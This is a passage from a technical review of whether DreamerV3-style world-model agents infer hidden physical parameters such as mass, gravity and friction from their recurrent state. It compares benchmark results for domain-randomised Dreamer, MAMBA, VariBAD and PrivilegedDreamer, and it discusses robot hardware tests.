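| Images, finger motion, touch | Pixels, finger motion, touch | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.57 |
| Images, finger motion, touch | The parameters themselves (separate recurrent network) | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.78 |

The separate network in the last row shows that the observations contained much more information about all three parameters than the probes found in the predictive models. The row with pixel targets is closest to Dreamer but comes from a single training run.

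The clearest result is for stiffness, which mainly affects contact force and hardly changes how the object moves. Stiffness could be read from the recurrent state when the model had to predict touch, even if it never received touch as an input, but not when touch was only an input. When Tan and colleagues gradually reduced the weight of contact moments in the touch loss to zero, the score for stiffness fell from 0.49 to 0.00. They explain that encoding a parameter lowers the loss only if the parameter changes the expected value of something the model must predict.

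The result is partly encouraging for DreamerV3, because its decoder reconstructs every input. A touch sensor would automatically become a target, and the prior would have to predict whatever touch information z contains. But the result also supports the concern about small effects, because the state holds little information about a parameter that barely changes the targets. On recordings from a real robot, training on image features alone even made force harder to recover. A probe's R² for the current force fell from 0.91 on the untrained network to −0.16 on the trained one, but was 0.88 when force was among the training targets.

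Tan and colleagues also varied how far ahead the models had to predict. In one setting, adding targets 4 and 16 steps ahead to the next-step target raised the score for the object's velocity from 0.30 to 0.64. The longer-range targets helped because velocity hardly changes the next image but clearly changes the sixteenth. Velocity is not a hidden context, but the same reasoning may apply to one. DreamerV3 has no long-range targets.

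A low probe score does not prove that a model ignores a parameter. Drag can be observed only when the object glides freely, and linear probes recovered it poorly. But in the model's 16-step forecasts of glides, predicted distance fell with drag at almost exactly the correct rate. In another model, trained with extra targets designed to reveal the parameters, drag was almost perfectly readable from the state during glides, but the model wrongly predicted that objects with more drag would glide farther.

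For mass, the same extra targets raised the probe score from 0.10 to 0.48, but the predicted effect of a push depended on mass only about a quarter as strongly as it should have, and the error in that prediction did not fall. Finding mass in h with a probe would therefore not be enough to show that DreamerV3 uses it to predict the results of actions.

### Imagination without observations

The world model's use of the context matters most in imagination, because the actor learns there. Starting from h and z computed on recorded data, the model predicts 15 steps ahead. At each step the actor chooses an action from h and z, f updates h, and the prior supplies the next ẑ. The critic estimates the rewards beyond the last step. Since the actor's only inputs are h and z, it can adapt to the mass only if at least one of them reflects it.

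No real observation can correct h during these 15 steps. If h wrongly indicates a light cart, the model will predict the motion and rewards of a light cart. The trajectory will look consistent, and the actor will learn from it. When the agent acts in the real environment, new observations can correct the mistake.

In principle, imagination could still handle an uncertain context. Suppose h represents even odds between the two masses. The prior then sometimes produces the outcome of pushing a light cart and sometimes a heavy one. The update f treats an imagined ẑ like a real z, so each outcome shifts later predictions towards the corresponding mass. Across many trajectories, the actor would train on both possibilities in the right proportions and could learn the cautious 2.4 N push for when h leaves the mass uncertain. Unlike RMA's policy, Dreamer's actor trains on the same kind of uncertain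 memory that it will have at deployment.

The actor could even learn to make a test push, because an imagined push also makes h more informative, which may raise later rewards. A perfect RSSM would in effect simulate the Bayes-adaptive MDP. This argument assumes an ideal model, and real ones fall short in at least two ways.

One problem is that the prior samples the discrete variables in z independently. *Efficient World Models with Context-Aware Tokenization* (2024) identifies this as a potential limitation of RSSM-like models, because they do not represent the joint distribution of future latent states. Suppose one variable describes a robot's speed, another describes the bend in its knees, and both depend on a payload that is equally likely to be light or heavy. If h does not yet indicate which, half of the imagined steps will pair the speed for one payload with the knee bend for the other.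 f then uses this impossible combination to compute the next h, which may therefore hold an unreliable estimate of the payload. L_rep reduces the problem by making z more predictable, but it may do so by removing details that reveal the context.

Imagined trajectories can also drift towards familiar situations. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) trained RSSMs on images of four simulated control tasks, with five runs for each. They had the models imagine 50 steps ahead, then executed the same actions in the simulator. The imagined body positions became less and less accurate, but the trajectories did not look unstable. Those that began in unfamiliar states moved towards regions of the latent space that were common in training.

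Berger and colleagues measured uncertainty by the disagreement among five extra networks that predicted the next latent state, but this usual warning signal also failed. For unfamiliar starting states, disagreement was high at first, then soon fell to the level for familiar ones, even as the position error grew. The models also consistently predicted more reward than the simulator gave, probably because the familiar states were mostly ones in which a trained agent performs well. When the models received real observations at every step, their reward predictions were accurate.

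Hidden context might drift in the same way. In imagined trajectories, a robot with an unusually heavy payload could gradually start to behave like one with a typical payload, and the actor would then train on physics that is too easy. Berger and colleagues did not vary the physics, so this is a conjecture. They also left out most of DreamerV3's other changes to the original agent, and their trajectories were more than three times as long as DreamerV3's 15 imagined steps, which gives errors more time to accumulate.

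## How well does Dreamer infer hidden context without a separate encoder?

Domain-randomised Dreamer is DreamerV3 trained across random contexts, with nothing added to help it identify them. *Dreaming of Many Worlds* (Prasanna, Farid and colleagues, 2024) compared it with a version trained in a single context and with two versions given the true context as an input. Röder and colleagues later reran these baselines when they tested DALI.

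### Four versions of DreamerV3

The four agents differ in what they learn about the context c:

- Default-context Dreamer trains only on the task's standard physics.
- Domain-randomised Dreamer trains on varied physics and never receives c.
- Concatenated-context Dreamer trains on varied physics and receives c as part of every observation.
- The contextual RSSM, or cRSSM, trains on varied physics and feeds c directly into the world model, the actor and the critic.

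The cRSSM has the same components as the ordinary RSSM, with c as an extra input to some of them:

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, c)

ẑₜ ~ p(zₜ | hₜ)

zₜ ~ q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ)

x̂ₜ ~ p(xₜ | hₜ, zₜ, c), r̂ₜ ~ p(rₜ | hₜ, zₜ, c), n̂ₜ ~ p(nₜ | hₜ, zₜ, c)

aₜ ~ π(aₜ | hₜ, zₜ, c), with critic v(hₜ, zₜ, c).

The prior and posterior receive c only through h. If s stands for h and z together, training maximises a lower bound on the log-probability of the observations given the actions and the context:

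ln p(x₁, …, x_T | actions, c) ≥ Σ { E[ln p(xₜ | sₜ, c)] − KL[q(sₜ | history, c) ‖ p(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, c)] }.

This is Dreamer's usual trade-off between reconstruction and predictability, with every term conditioned on c.

The two informed agents differ in whether their memory must retain the context c. The cRSSM receives c again at every imagined step, so h doesn't need to store it. Concatenated-context Dreamer receives c only with real observations, so during imagination h and z, the actor's only inputs, must retain its value. Domain-randomised Dreamer must both infer the context and retain it.

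The two tasks, CartPole and Walker, come from CARL, a benchmark that varies the physics of standard control problems. In Walker, a simulated two-legged robot learns to walk.

| Parameter | Training range | Test values |
|---|---|---|
| Gravity, both tasks | 4.9 to 14.7 | 0.98 to 19.6 |
| Pole length, CartPole | 0.35 to 0.75 | 0.1 to 1.0 |
| Motor strength, Walker | 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.1 to 2.0 |

Prasanna and colleagues drew 100 training contexts uniformly from these ranges, varying either one parameter or both. The agents observed either state features or camera images. They trained for 50,000 steps on CartPole and 500,000 on Walker, with ten runs per agent and 50 test episodes in each context.

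A score of 0 matches the best random policy, and a score of 1 matches an expert. The expert is the best of five Dreamer agents trained only in the test context, or in the nearest context that had an expert. The experts always used features, so high scores are harder to reach for agents that see images. The table gives the interquartile mean (the average of the middle half of the scores), first for interpolation and then for extrapolation.

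| Task, input and varied parameter | Default context | Domain-randomised | Concatenated | cRSSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, features, both | 1.000 / 0.945 | 1.000 / 0.989 | 1.000 / 0.970 | 1.000 / 0.997 |
| CartPole, images, gravity | 1.000 / 0.938 | 1.000 / 0.995 | 1.000 / 0.997 | 1.000 / 1.000 |
| CartPole, images, pole length | 0.677 / 0.059 | 1.000 / 0.169 | 1.000 / 0.210 | 1.000 / 0.374 |
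| CartPole, images, both | 0.901 / 0.038 | 1.000 / 0.149 | 1.000 / 0.257 | 1.000 / 0.334 |
| Walker, features, gravity | 0.903 / 0.561 | 0.967 / 0.764 | 0.966 / 0.769 | 0.985 / 0.806 |
| Walker, features, motor strength | 0.885 / 0.479 | 0.959 / 0.571 | 0.926 / 0.597 | 0.998 / 0.674 |
| Walker, features, both | 0.842 / 0.520 | 0.966 / 0.764 | 0.972 / 0.727 | 0.982 / 0.677 |
| Walker, images, gravity | 0.940 / 0.546 | 0.945 / 0.708 | 0.966 / 0.733 | 0.959 / 0.710 |
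| Walker, images, motor strength | 0.959 / 0.461 | 0.947 / 0.571 | 0.983 / 0.635 | 0.994 / 0.623 |
| Walker, images, both | 0.915 / 0.503 | 0.952 / 0.666 | 0.965 / 0.724 | 0.988 / 0.691 |

Inside the training range, domain-randomised Dreamer scores close to the maximum, with 1.000 in every CartPole setting and at least 0.945 on Walker. Knowing the true context never adds more than 0.047. Outside the training range, the cRSSM beats domain-randomised Dreamer in ten of twelve tests and ties in one. Domain-randomised Dreamer does better only on Walker with features and both parameters varied, where it scores 0.764 and the cRSSM 0.677. The twelve tests include two CartPole settings left out of the table, in which every agent scores at least 0.987.

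### Does a high score mean that Dreamer inferred the context?

CartPole with features does not require inferring the context, so a high score on it is not evidence of inference. Default-context Dreamer, which trained with only one gravity and one pole length, scores 1.000 in interpolation and at least 0.945 in extrapolation. A single policy evidently works in almost every context, as Doshi-Velez and Konidaris found when they varied the pole's mass and length.

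The largest differences in the table, for pole length from images, are also poor evidence about inference, because the images show the pole's length. The out-of-range lengths are not hard to control, since with features default-context Dreamer scores 0.995 on them and domain-randomised Dreamer 0.996. Domain-randomised Dreamer also scores 0.995 on out-of-range gravity, which an image does not show. Its low score on out-of-range lengths from images (0.169) therefore seems to come from failing to interpret unfamiliar images rather than from failing to work out the physics from recent motion.

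The reconstructed images support this reading. For a pole longer than any in training, concatenated-context Dreamer draws the longest pole from training, while the cRSSM tries to add pixels to the end. For a very short pole, the cRSSM draws a short, slightly blurred one. Prasanna and colleagues attribute the difference to the discrete variables in z, which confine the concatenated context to values from training. When they gave the models an image of a pole of one length and the context value for another, the cRSSM's reconstruction followed the context value more closely than concatenated-context Dreamer's did. The cRSSM's score of 0.374 shows that access to the length helps it interpret unfamiliar images, but not enough to control the pole reliably.

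Walker is more informative, because its default-context agent, which never trained on varied physics, loses reward when the physics changes. With features, domain-randomised Dreamer closes between 65% and 89% of the interpolation gap between the default-context agent and the cRSSM. With images, it closes about half the gap when gravity and motor strength both vary and about a quarter when only gravity varies, but it scores slightly below the default-context agent when only motor strength varies.

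These figures still do not show whether Dreamer infers the context or moves cautiously enough not to need it. Training on varied physics could produce one robust gait that works across the whole range, which would also close much of the gap. Prasanna and colleagues did not train a randomised agent without memory, erase h during an episode or try to decode gravity from it. The results are consistent with good inference, but they show only that leaving out the context input lowers performance only slightly within the training range.

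Having to infer the context can lower Dreamer's scores more early in training. Prasanna and colleagues also tested the Walker agents after 100,000 steps, against experts that had trained equally long. With features and both parameters varied, the cRSSM, which is given the context, outscored domain-randomised Dreamer by 0.884 to 0.722 in interpolation and by 0.447 to 0.401 in extrapolation. By 500,000 steps, its interpolation lead had shrunk to 0.016 and domain-randomised Dreamer was ahead in extrapolation. Knowing the context seems to have helped mainly by speeding up learning in this setting. With images, however, domain-randomised Dreamer led at 100,000 steps, by 0.649 to 0.606.

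### Why the true context can hurt outside the training range

The reversal on Walker can happen even though the cRSSM has strictly more information, because the true context helps only if the networks respond to it sensibly. The cRSSM never trains on gravity above 14.7, so training doesn't determine how its memory update, output heads, actor and critic respond to 19.6. Varying two parameters makes the problem harder, because the same 100 training contexts must cover a square instead of a line, and in the extrapolation test both values lie outside their training ranges.

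Outside the training range, domain-randomised Dreamer infers context from unfamiliar motion instead of receiving an unfamiliar value as input. Its memory may represent that motion as something close to the most extreme context from training, which the actor has at least practised for. Yu, Tan and colleagues saw a similar effect with their universal policy, which did better outside the training range with predicted parameters than with true ones. This explanation is untested for Dreamer. It is also incomplete, because the cRSSM extrapolates better when only one Walker parameter varies.

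Tan and colleagues found another case where the true parameters helped little, in their simulation of a finger pushing objects. They froze a predictive model and trained new output heads to forecast how a different push would change an object's movement. When a head learned to match future image features, adding the true mass, drag and stiffness barely reduced its error. When a head learned to predict the change in movement directly, without the true parameters, the error fell from 0.34 to 0.19 (on a scale where 1 means predicting no effect). The training target limited the forecast more than missing information did. Similarly, domain-randomised Dreamer might score low on extrapolation because it fails to infer the context, or because its model or actor cannot use it.

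High reward is also a poor guide to what the model has learned. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) trained DreamerV3 and two other world models on three simple tasks with fixed physics: Pendulum, CartPole and Reacher (a two-jointed arm). They gave each model a recorded sequence of actions and had it predict its own latent states without further observations. They compared these predictions with the latent states the model computed when given the observations. They call the resulting R² "latent rollout consistency", and a perfect model would score 100% at every prediction horizon.

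DreamerV3 could earn high reward even when its predictions became inaccurate within a few steps. The models that learned from images also estimated velocity poorly. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest that task-specific shortcuts, or information in the policy and value networks, may compensate for a poor dynamics model. They confirmed this for TD-MPC2, another of the three agents, by removing its reward, value and policy heads and planning with the dynamics model alone. The image-based agents' rewards on Pendulum and CartPole then dropped sharply.

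The test may somewhat understate DreamerV3's accuracy. The recorded actions were random, so they probably led to states that a trained agent seldom visits. A deployed agent also corrects its internal state with a new observation at every step. Even so, if an agent can balance a pole with an inaccurate model of the pole's motion, it could also score well across contexts without estimating gravity accurately.

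### Dreamer against agents with a dedicated encoder

Rimon and colleagues' MAMBA paper compares DreamerV3 with VariBAD, whose separate encoder updates a belief at every step, and with HyperX, a later agent from the same line of work. In each trial, an agent attempts the same task several times in a row, and its return covers all the attempts. In the Rooms tasks, each of several rooms hides a goal. In the Reacher tasks, an arm must find one to four hidden goals in a fixed order. In the point robot task, the agent must find a goal on a semicircle, and in Escape Room it must find a hidden door.

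| Task | VariBAD | HyperX | DreamerV3 | MAMBA | Training steps in millions: VariBAD / HyperX / DreamerV3 and MAMBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot | 218.0 | 204.0 | 241.1 | 242.2 | 10 / 15 / 2 |
| Rooms-3 | 158.7 | 111.8 | 137.5 | 156.2 | 100 / 100 / 6 |
| Rooms-4 | 88.1 | 14.1 | 115.0 | 136.7 | 100 / 100 / 6 |
| Rooms-5 | 0.9 | −15.8 | 96.5 | 113.1 | 100 / 100 / 6 |
| Rooms-6 | −11.0 | −15.7 | 69.5 | 94.5 | 100 / 100 / 6 |
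| Reacher-1 | 473.7 | 505.9 | 552.0 | 655.5 | 150 / 150 / 10 |
| Reacher-2 | 46.6 | 30.0 | 247.4 | 285.8 | 150 / 150 / 10 |
| Reacher-3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 183.6 | 325.0 | 150 / 150 / 10 |
| Reacher-4 | 0.0 | −0.5 | 0.4 | 77.7 | 150 / 150 / 10 |
| Escape Room | 70.7 | 66.9 | 68.2 | 73.9 | 20 / 20 / 4 |

The returns are averages over four training runs, each tested on 1,000 new tasks. Unmodified DreamerV3 beats VariBAD on eight of the ten tasks with a fifth or less of the training data. VariBAD clearly beats DreamerV3 on Rooms-3 and narrowly beats MAMBA there, but it needs about 17 times as many steps. The VariBAD score for Rooms-4 probably overstates how well the ordinary version does. In a separate test, 88.1 is the score of the version that predicts only about ten nearby transitions, while ordinary VariBAD scores 14.1.

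Rimon and colleagues attribute VariBAD's decline as the number of rooms grows to its whole-trial decoder, which has to account for every hidden goal at once, whereas Dreamer can deal with the current room. They support this with a bound on how much reward an agent loses by estimating the distribution of tasks from N training examples. If a task consists of K independent parts with D unknown numbers each, and the agent estimates the parts separately, the loss grows no faster than

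K · (log N / N)^(α / (2α + D)),

where α describes how smooth the distribution is. Estimating everything together replaces D in the exponent with K·D. For four rooms with one unknown each and α = 1, halving the bound takes roughly 8 times as many training tasks with separate estimates and 64 times as many with a joint one. Hidden physics, which can affect every step, offers no such shortcut.

Better inference probably isn't the only reason for Dreamer's advantage. Dreamer also trains its policy in imagination and has a much larger recurrent network, and VariBAD is sensitive to its settings. Three published VariBAD configurations scored 473.7, 104.6 and 20.4 on Reacher-1.

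RL², a recurrent policy trained on reward alone, beat unmodified DreamerV3 on Escape Room and on Reacher with one goal (595.8 against 552.0), two goals (404.0 against 247.4) and three goals (390.6 against 183.6). It also beat MAMBA on Escape Room, using five times as much data, and on Reacher with two and three goals, though Rimon and colleagues acknowledge only the Escape Room result. A recurrent policy can therefore find and remember a hidden goal without a world model or a dedicated encoder.

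### Encoding the whole trial

Rimon and colleagues designed MAMBA to keep the evidence that DreamerV3 loses by training on 64-step windows. A Reacher-1 trial has three attempts of 300 steps each. If a window begins midway through the third attempt, the arm may be heading straight for a goal it found in the first, but the model has no record of where that goal is.

MAMBA instead runs the RSSM through each trial from the first step. It computes the world model and policy losses only at randomly chosen steps, so it updates on the same number of latent states as Dreamer. Early in training, when the RSSM is still inaccurate, MAMBA uses only the beginning of each trial, then gradually extends that portion to the full trial.

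The fairest comparison is with Dreamer-Tune, a DreamerV3 agent with the same network sizes and other settings as MAMBA. Rimon and colleagues list reward and time inputs among MAMBA's modifications, but they also describe Dreamer-Tune as MAMBA with the original sampling, which implies that it received these inputs too. Dreamer-Tune's return of 142.6 on Rooms-3 also suggests that it received the reward, since MAMBA's return there falls from 156.2 to 11.5 without that input. The difference between the two agents should therefore mostly reflect the change from short windows to whole trials.

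Encoding whole trials raised the return from 71.0 to 94.5 on Rooms-6, from 503.4 to 655.5 on Reacher-1 and from 76.9 to 325.0 on Reacher-3. It made almost no difference for the point robot (239.7 against 242.2), whose trials last only 200 steps. On an image-based version of Reacher, MAMBA scored 215.6 and both Dreamer agents scored 62.7, with a standard deviation of about 63 for each.

In a task closer to hidden physics, a simulated humanoid must run in an unknown direction, and its reward at every step depends on its speed in that direction. A few steps are enough to identify the direction, so a 64-step window should contain all the evidence an agent needs. MAMBA still scored 15% more than Dreamer-Tune (2,406 against 2,096). Encoding the whole trial may therefore help even when the model could quickly infer the context again, perhaps because fewer training predictions start from an empty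 memory.

Processing a full trial takes more computing time because an RSSM handles a sequence one step at a time, and a 900-step trial is 14 times as long as Dreamer's window. Both Dreamer agents ran faster than MAMBA on Reacher-1, though MAMBA was no slower than VariBAD or HyperX. In one test, gradually extending the trial length cut training time from 44 hours to 34 with about the same return.

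MAMBA's results are for the first version of DreamerV3, not the revised one that stores its recurrent states. None of the tasks has a hidden mass, friction or motor strength. The hidden door in Escape Room does change the dynamics, because it determines where the robot can leave the room. A windy version of the point-robot task adds a new random force at every step, but this force is noise, not context that can be inferred.

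### Robots that keep training

Most of the published evidence on RSSM agents in the real world comes from continued weight updates, not from inference in the recurrent state.

Wu, Escontrela and colleagues (2022), in *DayDreamer*, trained DreamerV2 on four robots without a simulator. A Unitree A1 learned to roll over, stand up and walk in about an hour. The researchers then started pushing it with a pole, and within ten minutes it learned to withstand light pushes or roll back onto its feet. A robot arm that had trained after sunset performed badly when sunlight fell on the scene, and recovered in about five hours. The agent kept training in both cases, so the recovery doesn't show that it used its memory to identify the change.

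The same study includes one clear case of inference from history. A Sphero Ollie, a small wheeled robot, had to drive to a fixed location using images from an overhead camera. The robot looks the same from both ends, so a single image does not show which way it is facing, and the agent had to infer this from earlier images. It learned the task within two hours. But heading, unlike a context, changes whenever the robot turns, and a model-free agent did about as well.

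None of the DayDreamer experiments varied the robot's physical parameters. An agent that trains on a single robot with a constant mass doesn't need to infer that mass, because its weights can encode it. The RSSM needs to represent mass in h only if mass differs between training episodes.

Newer systems deliberately update their weights. *Reward-Free Continual Adaptation for Resilient Space Robots* (2026) trains DreamerV3's world model in simulation and updates only its transition dynamics after deployment. *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) describes DreamerV3 agents that detect unfamiliar conditions and start fine-tuning automatically. Both methods are meant for changes that the recurrent state cannot handle by itself.

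*Dream to Remember* (2026) trained an RSSM once, on six hours of data from a human operating a Franka robot arm. With the RSSM and the robot's original policy both frozen, the system then learned to steer the policy in rollouts generated by the RSSM. Success rates on three real tasks started at 50–55% and rose by 40, 20 and 30 percentage points. This is good evidence that an RSSM can predict a real robot well enough to train on, but the experiments used only one arm and did not test hidden physics.

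### Robots with a frozen world model

Lai, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *World Model-based Perception for Visual Legged Locomotion*, came closer to testing inference in the recurrent state, h. They trained an RSSM in simulation with randomised physical parameters and ran it on a real A1 robot without further training. The model updates h ten times a second from joint and body measurements and depth images. A separate policy uses h and the latest body measurements to act 50 times a second. The policy trains in the simulator rather than in imagination, and its gradients do not reach the RSSM, so the RSSM learns what to store in h only from prediction.

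With this predictive memory, the agent nearly matched a privileged teacher in simulation. On gaps up to 90 cm wide, its average return was 32.4, compared with 32.8 for the teacher and 27.1 for a recurrent student trained to imitate that teacher. On the real robot, the agent crossed 85 cm gaps and climbed onto a 55 cm platform.

However, the robot mainly had to remember the shape of the ground. Its camera faces forward, so it saw the terrain now under its feet about a second earlier. Lai and colleagues found that training on one-second sequences already gave acceptable results, though they used 6.4-second sequences elsewhere and note that longer sequences can help the model perceive the dynamics. When they plotted h for six kinds of terrain, the terrains formed clearly separate groups, except for slopes and climbs, which overlapped. They attribute this overlap partly to similar depth images.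 They did not check whether h also separates low from high friction, or a light robot from a heavy one.

One result is an indirect sign that h holds physical information. Removing the joint and body measurements from the world model lowered the return slightly on most terrains, and when the robot had to tilt its body to fit through a narrow opening, the return fell from 34.7 to 30.8. Lai and colleagues suggest that predicting these measurements helps the model capture physical properties. But the measurements also describe the robot's own pose, which the model needs in order to predict what the camera will see.

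Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report the closest hardware test of a hidden parameter in *Learning Task-Invariant Properties via Dreamer*. They attached a 2 kg weight to the right side of a Unitree Go2 and ran three agents on four obstacles, with ten trials each. The first agent used Lai and colleagues' method. The second, DreamTIP, also trains the RSSM to predict quantities that a language model selected as likely to matter whatever the dynamics, such as foot-contact stability and clearance above the terrain. The third was DreamTIP after fine-tuning on a few real trajectories, with the recurrent module and the policy frozen.

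| Agent | Stairs, 16 cm | Climb, 52 cm | Tilt, 33 cm | Crawl, 25 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lai and colleagues' method | 100% | 10% | 40% | 70% |
| DreamTIP, no fine-tuning | 100% | 90% | 50% | 80% |
| DreamTIP, fine-tuned | 100% | 100% | 80% | 100% |

The jump from 10% to 90% on the climb is too large to be chance, and it happened without updating the network's weights on the robot. The extra prediction targets evidently made the recurrent state more useful. The state may still not have identified the added weight, since Liang and colleagues chose the targets to make the agent less sensitive to the dynamics. In simulated climbing and tilting tests, their targets also worked better than training the model to predict privileged information, such as friction and the centre of mass, directly. This comparison favours their method somewhat, because they reported the best of three sets of targets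 from each language model. The further gains in the last row came from updating the network's weights, and with ten trials per obstacle, most of them are small enough to be chance.

The weight was probably a mild challenge. A Go2 weighs about 15 kg and is about 30 cm wide, so 2 kg on its side moves the centre of mass by less than 2 cm, while training in simulation had shifted it by up to 5 cm. Every agent carried the weight in every trial, so we can't tell how much it contributed to the first agent's failure on the climb. Liang and colleagues attribute that agent's poor results to the Go2 being heavier and larger than the robot in earlier tests.

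## Does adding an explicit context estimator to Dreamer help?

Two studies added a context encoder to Dreamer and compared it with Dreamer alone. *PrivilegedDreamer* (Byrd, Crandell and colleagues, 2025) trained the encoder on the simulator's true parameters, while DALI (Röder and colleagues) trained it without labels, by using its output to help predict the next observation. Both encoders raised scores, but the gains varied widely. On a simulated two-legged walker with state inputs, the gain was 7% in one study and 4% in the other. Gains were much larger on tasks where the hidden parameter determines what the agent should do, and in some tests far outside the training range.

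### An encoder trained on the true parameters

PrivilegedDreamer adds an LSTM to DreamerV2. At every step the LSTM reads the state x and the previous action, and outputs an estimate ĉ of the hidden parameters, such as an object's mass. The RSSM takes ĉ as an input, and a new output head estimates the parameters a second time from h and z. With c̃ for this second estimate, the changed parts are:

- **Context encoder:** ĉₜ ~ η(ĉₜ | xₜ, aₜ₋₁), where the LSTM's memory supplies the earlier steps
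- **Posterior:** zₜ ~ q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ, ĉₜ)
- **Parameter head:** c̃ₜ ~ p(c̃ₜ | hₜ, zₜ)
- **Actor and critic:** π(aₜ | hₜ, zₜ, xₜ, c̃ₜ) and v(hₜ, zₜ, xₜ, c̃ₜ)

Each estimate adds one term to Dreamer's loss. The two terms are −ln η(c | xₜ, aₜ₋₁) and −ln p(c | hₜ, zₜ), and each falls as its estimate approaches the true context value c. The agent needs c only during training.

During imagination the LSTM receives no new observations, so the actor relies on c̃ and the decoder's reconstruction of the state. The LSTM makes the context easier to infer, but the head computes c̃ from h and z alone, so the RSSM still has to retain the parameter through every imagined step.

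Byrd and colleagues tested the agent on five simulated tasks. In Walker, a two-legged robot runs on ground of unknown friction, and in Pendulum the agent swings a pole of unknown mass upright. In Throwing, a paddle throws a ball of unknown mass into a goal. In Sorting, a Kuka robot arm must carry heavier objects to the left and lighter ones to the right. In Pointmass, two motors of unknown strength move a point to a target, which lies farther from the centre when the motors are stronger. The reward in Sorting and Pointmass therefore depends directly on the hidden parameter.

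Every agent trained for 2 million steps with three random seeds, and the scores are averages over 100 episodes per seed. SAC (soft actor-critic) and PPO normally have no memory.

| Task | Hidden parameter | PrivilegedDreamer | DreamerV2 | SAC | PPO | RMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | Friction, 0.05 to 4.5 | 766 | 716 | 475 | 80 | 75 |
| Pendulum | Mass, 0.1 to 2 times normal | 563 | 289 | 455 | 470 | 517 |
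| Throwing | Ball's mass, 0.2 to 1 times normal | 789 | 706 | 946 | 707 | 625 |
| Sorting | Object's mass, 0.2 to 1 times normal | 555 | 168 | 75 | 230 | 82 |
| Pointmass | Strength of each motor, 1 to 2 times normal | 670 | 488 | 393 | 546 | 545 |
| Mean | | 669 | 473 | 469 | 407 | 369 |

PrivilegedDreamer's mean is 41% above DreamerV2's. Byrd and colleagues list no separate test ranges, so the scores seem to cover only conditions like those in training. They also used only three seeds, which is few for results this variable. On Pendulum, the standard deviation was 147 for PrivilegedDreamer and 214 for DreamerV2, so much of the difference of 274 between their means could be due to chance.

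DreamerV2's low scores may have causes other than poor inference. PPO matched or beat it on every task except Walker, apparently without memory. SAC scored highest on Throwing, which suggests an agent can throw well without inferring the ball's mass from history. Byrd and colleagues suspect a world model's errors add up over the ball's flight, which would put both Dreamer agents at a disadvantage.

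### Why the gain is largest in Sorting

Sorting accounts for 40% of PrivilegedDreamer's total gain over DreamerV2. An agent that cannot tell heavy objects from light ones will often deliver to the wrong side, and no single position suits both. In Walker, DreamerV2 earned 93% of PrivilegedDreamer's score without ĉ, so it either inferred the friction on its own or found a way of running that suits most surfaces.

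Missing context also makes imagination less useful. If h does not contain the object's mass, the reward head can only predict the average reward for each destination, so the actor learns little from imagined trajectories about where to take the object. In principle, the errors in those reward predictions should train h to store the mass. But in Sorting, a separate controller makes the arm follow the path the policy chooses, which probably hides much of a heavier load's effect on the motion. The RSSM would then have to infer the mass from a weak signal. In Pointmass, where every movement reveals the motors' strength, DreamerV2 fell short by much less. This explanation is conjecture, because Byrd and colleagues did not measure how strongly each parameter affects the observations.

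The overall mean therefore overstates the benefit for a robot whose goal does not depend on its physics. On the three tasks with a fixed reward function, the average gain is 24%, and two thirds of that comes from the noisy Pendulum results.

### The same labels without the LSTM

PrivilegedDreamer's encoder learns from labels that plain DreamerV2 never receives, so the labels alone might explain the gain. Two partial versions of the agent test this. The first adds only the parameter head to DreamerV2, so the labels train h and z directly, and its mean score was 442. The second also passes the head's estimate to the actor and critic, and it scored 473. Plain DreamerV2 also scored 473, so the labels helped only when the agent also had the LSTM.

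The partial versions also produced worse estimates. In the full agent, the estimate came within 5% of the true value after a few steps of an episode. The version with the head and the extra actor and critic inputs took more than 500 steps on Pointmass, and the version with only the head settled on wrong values on Pendulum and Pointmass. DreamerV2's recurrent state evidently learned these parameters poorly, even though the true values were available in training. This is plausibly because the LSTM reads the states directly and is trained on a single loss, whereas h receives each state through a random sample of z and must also support every other prediction.

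The LSTM's success may not extend to harder estimation problems. Byrd and colleagues varied only one number per task, or two in Pointmass. Explicit estimation failed in Kumar and colleagues' tests, where the context had 17 numbers. Byrd and colleagues expect that legged robots will need a different approach, because a few simulator parameters may not reproduce real dynamics precisely.

### Other explanations for PrivilegedDreamer's gain

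PrivilegedDreamer's actor and critic also receive the state x directly, which Byrd and colleagues found beneficial. They do not say whether the partial versions had this input. The input could matter a good deal, as it did for Beck and colleagues' recurrent agents.

The study also lacks two useful controls. An LSTM trained on prediction instead of labels would show whether the second network helps on its own. A Dreamer agent given the true parameters as input would show how much perfect estimates could help. Byrd and colleagues argue that the LSTM learns so quickly that its estimates are almost as good as the true values for most of training, but they did not compare the two.

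Another problem is that the baseline is DreamerV2, although DreamerV3 had been available since 2023. DreamerV2's scores on Pendulum varied so much between seeds that some of the shortfall may come from unreliable training, and a newer version might train more reliably.

The comparison with RMA is weaker still. Kumar and colleagues trained their teacher for 1.2 billion steps, while Byrd and colleagues allowed only 2 million, which they suspect was too few for RMA and PPO. According to their description, Byrd and colleagues also trained the student to match the parameters themselves instead of an encoding, which makes it closer to explicit identification than to the original RMA. The baseline's mean of 369 is therefore little evidence against RMA.

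Byrd and colleagues justify the separate LSTM partly by citing T-MCL, by Seo and colleagues, as evidence that recurrent memory captures hidden parameters poorly. But the only recurrent model Seo and colleagues tested was ReBAL, which is not an RSSM, and they took its failure to improve clearly on PETS as a sign that adapting a dynamics model by meta-learning is difficult. The partial versions of PrivilegedDreamer support the claim better than this citation does. Similarly, Röder and colleagues cite *Dreaming of Many Worlds* for DreamerV3's limited ability to retain information about its environment, but that study did not try to read the context from h.

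### Using labels inside the RSSM

Other researchers have improved Dreamer by using privileged information without a separate history encoder. Informed Dreamer trains the decoder to predict the privileged information instead of the observation. *Reinformed Dreamer* (Lambrechts, Bolland and colleagues, 2026) identifies a flaw in this design. The posterior computes z from h and the current observation, so z cannot record privileged details that neither contains, and the decoder can at best learn the average of those details.

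Their remedy is to add a second posterior that receives the privileged information, but only during training. The prior learns to match it, and the ordinary posterior learns to match the prior. If the privileged information included a hidden mass, the prior would have to predict that mass from h, so training would push the memory to infer it. PrivilegedDreamer's partial versions lacked this mechanism, which may be one reason the labels did not help them.

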